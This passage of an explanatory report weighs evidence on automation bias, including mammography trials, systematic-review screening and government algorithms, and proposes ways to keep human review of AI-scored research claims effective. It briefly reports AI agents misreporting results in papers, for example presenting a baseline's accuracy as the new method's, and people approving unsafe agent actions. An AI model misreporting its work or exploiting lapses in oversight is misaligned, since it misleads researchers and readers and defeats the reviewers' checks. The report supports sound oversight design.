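Breast screening resembles a review gate because software scores many scans, nearly all of them healthy, and a radiologist decides what happens next. Researchers have tested this use of software in large trials, which nobody has done for claim scores. Like the evidence from literature reviews and government, the results apply to research pipelines only by analogy.

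### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what looked like an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

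| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table has no figures for reading without AI, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

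A passed claim is more like a scan on which the software marks nothing. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 scans with and without AI. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This study did measure unaided reading, so it gives a better idea of how much a false pass can impair human review, although the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

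Experience protects people from automation bias in some studies but not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. But Roy and colleagues cite a study of older detection software for mammograms that found nearly the reverse. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating.

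### A pull towards the software's threshold

One explanation for that reversal is that software pulls all readers towards its own balance of misses and false alarms, which worsens the best readers' performance most. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found such a pull. Three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it after a six-week break.

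| Who read the scans | Cancers found | Healthy scans cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' results fell between their unaided results and the AI's. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

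The AI mainly reassured the radiologists. When they reread the scans with AI, they changed their verdict from suspicious to clear in 168 readings and from clear to suspicious in only six. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 cleared a scan from a woman with cancer. The radiologists were less likely to clear a scan when they had seen more signs of cancer themselves, clearing about a quarter of the scans with one sign but at most 6% of those with three or more. Because they always read without AI first, practice may explain some of the changes.

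The first two rows of the table show how rarity may affect detection. The original radiologists, working in ordinary screening where cancer is rare, found 61% of these cancers. The study radiologists found 81% when half of the scans had cancer, but they raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. The comparison is rough because the original radiologists were different people and had more information about each woman, but it suggests that people find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare.

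### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and AI can screen well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

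Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial resembles a pipeline in which a person reviews every claim and a second person reviews the riskiest ones. It is therefore not evidence for letting claims that pass automated scoring through unread.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on higher-risk scans, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists and called this a "beneficial bias". A high score would make a radiologist less likely to overlook a cancer, and a low one would make a false alarm less likely.

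*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers before the next screening or within two years of a clear one.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
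| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The improvement in interval cancers was much smaller. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make this outcome materially worse.

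Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so most of the increase comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would presumably have appeared more than two years later or never caused symptoms. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans scored in the top 1.2%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not simply obeying the software.

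Studies in other countries have tested different arrangements:

- In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.
- In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI in place of one of the two radiologists found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, so its score could not influence their first reading.
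- In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. England began an even larger trial in November 2026, involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

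### Good averages and hidden errors

The trials are consistent with the experiments in which AI misled radiologists. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the cases where the software is right, so it is a poor measure of how people respond to the software's mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, their overall accuracy would be about 62%. With only 2% wrong, it would be about 78%, even if the radiologists were just as easy to mislead.

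MASAI also compared AI support with pairs of radiologists who missed about a quarter of the cancers. AI support could mislead some radiologists and still perform better than the pairs overall by helping others. The published results do not show how many of the roughly 82 interval cancers a radiologist would have spotted without a reassuring score.

People and software also tend to miss some of the same cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers diagnosed after a negative screening in patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. For 15 of these cancers, the AI had given a low score or marked a different part of the breast.

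Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found more scepticism. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. When the first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. The reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the AI had read the scan first, and in 13.6% when they did not know this.

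That scepticism mainly helped them reject false alarms, which the AI raised more often than the human readers did. The reviewers also knew the AI's error rates in advance. Across AI and human first readers, they rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

### Screening papers for a systematic review

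A systematic review collects every study that meets fixed criteria on a question. The first search can return thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and two people traditionally screen each one. Software can rank the abstracts so that people read the most promising first, or a language model can exclude some outright.

In a literature review that uses automated screening, an abstract that nobody reads is like a claim that passes automated scoring when people check only flagged claims. If the abstract was relevant, the review's conclusions rest on incomplete evidence, and readers can't tell this from the finished paper.

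In 2025 four of the main organisations in the field, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, published a joint position statement on AI. They hold the people who write a review responsible for it, expect them to supervise the AI they use, and ask them to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

With ranked abstracts, people need to know when they can stop reading. A long run of irrelevant abstracts feels like a good reason, but a relevant study with unusual wording could still be near the bottom of the list. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a test based on a random sample of the unread abstracts. With invented figures, it works like this:

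1. Reviewers have read the top 4,000 of 10,000 ranked abstracts and found 190 relevant ones. They want to find at least 95% of all the relevant abstracts.
2. If they have fallen short, there must be more than 190 / 0.95 = 200 relevant abstracts in total. At least 11 must then be among the 6,000 unread ones.
3. They read a random sample of *n* unread abstracts. If 11 relevant ones remained, the chance of drawing none of them would be about (1 − *n*/6,000)¹¹.
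4. At *n* = 1,430, this chance drops just below 5%. If the sample contains no relevant abstracts, the reviewers can stop.

They have then read 5,430 abstracts instead of 10,000. If the sample had contained one relevant abstract, they would have needed a sample of about 2,000. Checking the result repeatedly as they read would also raise the risk of stopping too early.

The test does not depend on the quality of the ranking. A poor ranking would leave more of the relevant abstracts unread, so the reviewers would have to read for longer, but the 5% limit would still hold. Thresholds calibrated on past cases do not have this advantage.

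The test assumes that people recognise a relevant abstract when they read it, and using it for research claims would similarly assume that reviewers recognise a defect. In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, the scorer flagged 170 defective claims and passed 790 claims, 30 of which were defective. To show that they had found at least 95% of the defects, reviewers would have to check about 225 passed claims and find no defects. That sample would contain eight or nine defects on average, so a perfect reviewer would almost certainly discover that the scorer had missed too many. A reviewer who caught only 30% of defects in passed claims would have about a 7% chance of finding none and stopping by mistake.

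### Human oversight of government algorithms

Governments use algorithms to inform decisions about matters such as bail and welfare benefits, and they often promise that a person will supervise the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) compares 41 policies that call for this supervision. Some restrict decisions made by software alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule the software, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

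Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In the experiments he reviews, people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argues that the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt. The agency and the vendor can point to the human supervisor as the safeguard, and that person may take the blame when something goes wrong.

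A research team could fall into the same circular reasoning by accepting a scorer with poor recall because a person signs off every claim, while that person signs off claims because the scorer has passed them.

MASAI partly answers Green by showing that people and software can work well together. But it also fits his proposed remedy, which is for agencies to produce evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that people can supervise it as planned, then submit that evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. The Swedish researchers tested their arrangement against ordinary screening before recommending it. Few policies, and no claim-score gates, have comparable evidence.

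Human discretion can introduce errors as well as remove them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender but could use their own judgement. Their responses to identical scores followed a racial pattern. The state did not require judges to record reasons for these choices, so nobody could assess the individual decisions, and only a later statistical study revealed the pattern.

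Lumbroso concludes that someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. A one-word approval is acceptable if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

### The EU's oversight rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

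Knowing about a limitation may not be enough to overcome it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automatic check covered only basic functionality, but they still missed most of the silent defects. Under Article 14, designers must at least address over-reliance instead of leaving it entirely to the user.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

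Article 14 will probably not cover most research pipelines even then. The Act excludes AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model may not qualify for that exclusion, but checking research claims is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For most research teams, a review gate will therefore remain voluntary.

### From scans to research claims

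Breast screening resembles a review gate fairly closely in two ways. Defects among passed claims are rare, though probably not as rare as cancers among screened women. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years, compared with 38 defects per 1,000 passed claims in the hypothetical batch. Reviewers also usually see a score before they decide, as the MASAI radiologists did.

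Cancer screening programmes can learn about their mistakes because a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, and cancer registries record many of the cases that screening missed. Teams running AI research pipelines can't rely on similar checks. A false research claim may never come to light, so a team could use a poor scorer for years without knowing.

Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time would find it just as hard to notice a scorer's low recall.

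Mammograms are also much more alike than research claims. Eleven of the 16 radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and they learned the outcome for the women they recalled. A reviewer at a stopping point might check a citation, then a sample size, then a causal conclusion, and may never have checked a similar claim before.

AI has helped doctors less with more varied problems. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the benefit was small because checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one, whereas a marked spot on a scan is quick to check. The trial did not test this explanation, but if it is right, MASAI is a better guide to reviewing the claim that accuracy rose to 84.6%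 than the claim that the new training schedule caused the gain.

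## Ways to keep human review effective

A team can change what reviewers see, require more work from them before they approve a claim, or measure how many defects they catch. No experiment has tested these remedies on claim scores in a research pipeline, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

Every remedy also takes time, and the hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims gives a rough idea of how much. The scorer passed 790 claims, including 30 defective ones, and reading all 790 takes 158 hours. Suppose again that reviewers catch 60% of defects when they read without scores and 30% when they can see that a claim passed.

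### Judging before the score appears

Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided should reduce anchoring. At a review gate, it could work like this:

1. The reviewer sees the claim and its evidence without the score.
2. The reviewer records a verdict, such as supported, unsupported or unclear.
3. The software locks that verdict and shows the score.
4. The reviewer keeps the verdict or enters a new one, and the log stores both.

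The queue has to mix flagged and passed claims, because a reviewer working through a list of passed claims already knows the result.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice, for example by asking people for their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people liked them less. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A team that chooses review software based on reviewers' preferences could therefore easily pick a less effective version.

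Forcing designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most, and they don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who dislike effortful thinking.

A milder approach is to show people only part of the AI's reasoning, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that this reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. A gate could similarly show reviewers the experiment log without highlighting the matching number.

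If recording a verdict takes one minute, doing so for 790 claims takes about 13 hours. If hiding the score raised the catch rate from 30% to 60%, reviewers would find nine more defects, with about an hour and a half of added work for each. This estimate assumes they already spend the full 12 minutes on each claim. Reviewers who had been skimming would need many more hours.

The stored verdicts also show how often reviewers drop an objection after seeing a pass. A team could send the claims where this happens to another reviewer. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography study, about a third of the changes from suspicious to clear were wrong.

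### Showing the evidence and what was not checked

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how on-screen information affects people who approve an AI agent's actions. The last two displays it tested arranged the same facts differently.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional approval prompt | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
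| Chronological log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 |
| Display designed around consequences | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop from 39 to 29 could be chance.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, but only about one in 26 passed claims in the hypothetical batch is defective. If the fullest display changed decisions by the same percentages as in the experiment, reviewers would catch about nine more defects but also return about 44 more sound claims. That may be worthwhile, since returning a sound claim usually wastes only time.

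A link to the relevant line of the log is probably more useful to a reviewer than a model-written paragraph justifying the score. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI answers, right or wrong. People judged better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and also favours explanations that help people verify an answer.

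Reviewers also need access to the part of the work where the error arose. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw only a coding agent's output never got it to complete a whole task. The agent made progress again once they could see its code.

Lumbroso recommends that every report on completed work name what its author did not verify. For the accuracy claim in the image classifier example, the screen could replace "0.96, supported" with three lines:

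- **Checked:** 84.6% matches the experiment log.
- **Evidence:** links to the log, the evaluation code and the test images.
- **Not checked:** whether any test images also appear in the training data.

The third line would lead the reviewer to the contaminated test data. The disclosure can list only gaps that somebody has thought of, and Lumbroso notes that it also needs checking.

Reviewers may stop reading if every claim comes with a long list of gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving AI agents that work with files. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A gate should probably list only the gaps that could overturn the claim.

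### A second independent reader

If two reviewers each catch 30% of the defects and their misses are independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%. In the hypothetical batch, the first would find nine defects and the second about six more. The second reading would take another 158 hours, or about 25 hours for each extra defect, so most teams would have time for it only on a paper's most important claims.

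The second reader should not see the first reader's verdict. In Sossavi and colleagues' screening study, radiologists who saw the first reading overlooked most of the cancers the first reader had missed. A passing score may also mislead both readers in the same way if both can see it.

Two independent readers can also give a rough estimate of how many defects remain. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's defects, so we can guess that the second reader catches about half of all defects. That reader found 10, so the total would be about 20. Together the readers found 16, which leaves about four. This estimate is probably too low, because a defect that is hard for one reader to find is usually hard for the other.

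Readers will often disagree about claims that need interpretation. Ding and colleagues had a second person classify ten of the research systems in their survey. The two agreed 90% of the time on what a system had released, but only 60% on how it checked novelty and 50% on how autonomous it was. The second person worked only from abstracts, which may explain some of the disagreement. A review step with two readers needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as adding a third reader or having the two discuss the claim while looking at the evidence.

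### A written reason for approval

At many gates, reviewers have to give a reason only when they reject something. Beck and colleagues found that people reject less when each rejection takes extra work. Requiring a reason for approval as well would remove that imbalance.

A reviewer's reason is useful if someone else can test it. Lumbroso proposes stating, for every consequential decision, what would have reversed it. For a claim that a new training schedule caused a gain, a reviewer might write: "Runs 14 and 31 differ only in schedule. I would have returned the claim if the batch size had changed too." Anyone can test this reason by comparing the two runs, whereas "Matches the log, looks fine" gives a second reader nothing to test.

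Lumbroso also suggests testing the record of an AI agent's decisions by having a second reader change one of the facts and try to predict from the record what the agent would do. A team could test its reviewers' reasons the same way. If nobody can predict from a reason whether the reviewer would have approved the claim with a different batch size, the reason is too vague.

Writing reasons for 790 approvals would take about 40 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers could save time by pasting in a stock phrase or having a language model write the reason. Lumbroso points out that an invented condition can at least fail when someone checks it. Lumbroso's evidence comes from a handful of mostly personal projects with no comparison group, so whether written reasons help reviewers catch more defects remains untested.

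### Seeded defects

A seeded defect is a known error that a team plants among real claims to see whether reviewers catch it. Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate, because the team knows which errors it planted.

If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted defects, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 57% and 83%. In the hypothetical batch, the reviewer would then miss between 5 and 13 of the 30 defects among the passed claims. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 planted defects, or 64 hours of reading. A reviewer who returned every claim would catch all 50, so the team also has to count how many sound claims the reviewer returns.

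The result applies only to defects like the planted ones. The team would learn little from planting a changed digit, because the scorer would probably have flagged it. The team should run each planted defect through the scorer and keep only those it doesn't flag. Good candidates include a baseline's accuracy reported as the new method's, or a real value taken from the wrong run. Agents made both errors in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked.

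Planting many defects at once might make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding 50 to the 790 passed claims, for example, would raise the share of defects from 3.8% to 9.5%. Planting five in each of ten batches of that size would raise it to only 4.4%, but getting the result would take longer.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for people who approve an AI agent's actions. The tester shows them harmless but materially wrong proposals and blocks each one before it can take effect.

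Research teams need the same protection, because a planted error that reached a published paper would be a fabricated result. A safe procedure could have five steps:

1. Someone outside the review plants the defect in a copy that exists only in the review software.
2. That person records the original and altered text in a separate register.
3. The software intercepts the reviewer's decision, so an approval cannot reach the paper and a return cannot start a new experiment.
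4. The software tells the reviewer about the planted defect as soon as the decision is final.
5. Before publication, the team builds the paper from the untouched original and searches it for every altered passage.

The last step guards against mix-ups between copies, such as the one in Zhang's project. The team should also keep planted claims out of any data the pipeline learns from, including the approval history that SmartPause uses.

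The team should tell reviewers that it plants defects, but not where. Otherwise the first one they find may feel like a trick, and they may start treating real errors as tests.

### Random audits of passed claims

A random audit measures how many defects got through. An auditor draws passed claims at random and checks them thoroughly without seeing their scores or earlier approvals. When people review only flagged claims, the audit may be the only time anyone reads a passed claim.

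If an auditor who catches every defect finds none in 300 claims, the 95% upper limit on the share of defective claims is about 1%. The same calculation gives the upper limit on a model judge's error rate when the judge makes no mistakes during calibration.

If an audit shows that at most 1% of claims have a defect the auditor would catch, but the auditor catches only 60% of defects, the limit on claims with any defect rises to 1% / 0.6 ≈ 1.7%. Planting known defects gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the 60% came from 50 planted defects, the true rate could be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to about 2.2%.

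An audit can also estimate the scorer's recall, which the studies of FabScore and ScientistOne did not measure. In the hypothetical batch, an auditor with a 60% catch rate would find about seven defects in 300 passed claims, which suggests about 12 in the sample and 31 among all 790 passed claims. Reviewers confirmed 170 defects among the flagged claims, so the estimated recall is 170 / (170 + 31) ≈ 85%. The audit takes 60 hours, compared with 158 for reading every passed claim.

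The audit should sample claims from many papers. At FabScore's average of 48 numerical claims per paper, 300 claims could come from six or seven papers. If those few had sound experiments, the audit would reveal little about the rest. Like a calibrated threshold, the audit result goes out of date when the pipeline changes.

### What a review log should record

Ding and colleagues argue that a record of approvals and rejections does not show that the reviewer could tell good work from bad. They examined 24 runnable systems, and for 88% of them the developers stated where people take part. But they found that developers often present human involvement as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how their accuracy is tracked.

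Approval rates barely distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones when defects are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the 790 passed claims, which contain 30 defects, and neither returns a sound claim. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of the defects returns 18 claims and approves 97.7%, while a careless one who catches 10% returns three and approves 99.6%. A manager who didn't know how many defects there were could easily conclude that the second reviewer had a better batch. Planting 50 known defects would make the difference easier to see, because the careful reviewer would catch about 30 of them and the careless one about five.

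Reviewers can also be active without checking carefully. One interviewee in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes" and "this did not work, fix this". In the same team's programming experiment, people usually did some further checking when there was a silent defect, but they often didn't test a relevant risk. A log that counted clicks or test runs would have made most of these reviews look thorough.

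A more useful log would have these entries:

| Entry | What it helps a later reader judge |
|---|---|
| What the screen showed, and when the score appeared | Whether the reviewer could have seen the defect |
| The verdicts before and after the score | How much the score changed the decision |
| The evidence opened, the tests run and their results | Whether the reviewer tested the claim itself |
| The reason, and what would have reversed the decision | Whether the decision holds up when someone else checks it |
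| What the reviewer did not check | Which risks remain |
| Time taken, edits and returns | Whether reviews are becoming hurried |
| Results from planted defects and audits | How many defects the reviewer catches |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends monitoring human review with measures such as the time taken, the rates of edits and rejections, and checks on a sample of reviews. It adds that if approvals are a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than its official settings suggest.

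Review time is the easiest entry to misuse, because a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open and do something else. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance which observations would show that the review works, and keeping a record that could prove otherwise. For example, a team might decide that a reviewer who catches fewer than half of the planted defects should not approve claims alone.

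### Testing whether the signer understands the paper

Another approach is to give authors a supervised exam on their own manuscript, as *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The exam measures "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess their part of the work critically.

Thirty-one researchers, mostly PhD students, tried a prototype. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers, and another 15 minutes for eight about a paper they had received the day before. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Some questions were about the reason for a choice the paper did not explain, and others were about when the main finding might fail.

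Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would therefore be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time.

The multiple-choice questions about planted errors worked worst, with an AUC of 0.595, because people could find the answers by searching the manuscript. Without them, the AUC rose to 0.934. Seeded defects at a gate could have the same weakness, because catching an error is little evidence of understanding if the reviewer can find it by searching the text.

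At best, the exam wrongly classed about 20% of authors as non-authors. If 100 of 1,000 papers came from people who did not understand them, and the exam identified all 100, it would also fail about 180 of the 900 genuine authors. Most of the people who failed would then be genuine authors. Payan and colleagues say a poor result should not by itself count as a violation of submission rules. They blame the errors mainly on rigid grading, and 16 participants disagreed with some of their marks.

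Preparation had mixed effects. One participant asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, close to the 53.1 they got on their own paper. The experiment did not include people who had generated a paper with AI and then had weeks to study it, the group a conference would most want to test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which also proposes testing people's understanding of AI-produced research, warns that the people responsible for the research might cheat to pass.

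As a simpler test, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is requiring every paper at its 2027 meeting to have a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes this and the other new rules as experiments. The committee worries that AI makes it easy for authors to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that these authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference.

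In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video talk with at least one listed author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person must give the talk. Reviewers mainly evaluate the paper, and the video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof. They do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. It is too early to know whether the rule works, because STOC will not tell authors its decisions until February 1, 2027, according to its *Call for Papers*.

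A good video is evidence that one author can explain the main ideas. It provides little evidence about the co-authors, and because nobody can interrupt with a question, the presenter could rehearse a script an AI wrote. The greCAPTCHA exam is harder to rehearse for, and it tests each author on their own contribution.

Neither test can establish that a claim is true. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that an author who is able to verify a paper may not have done so, that the work may still be wrong, and that a knowledgeable author can fabricate data. The image classifier paper's author could explain the training schedule perfectly without having compared the training and test images. A bad result on either test is not evidence against a claim either, since a theorem with a valid Lean proof is true even if the paper's author cannot explain it.
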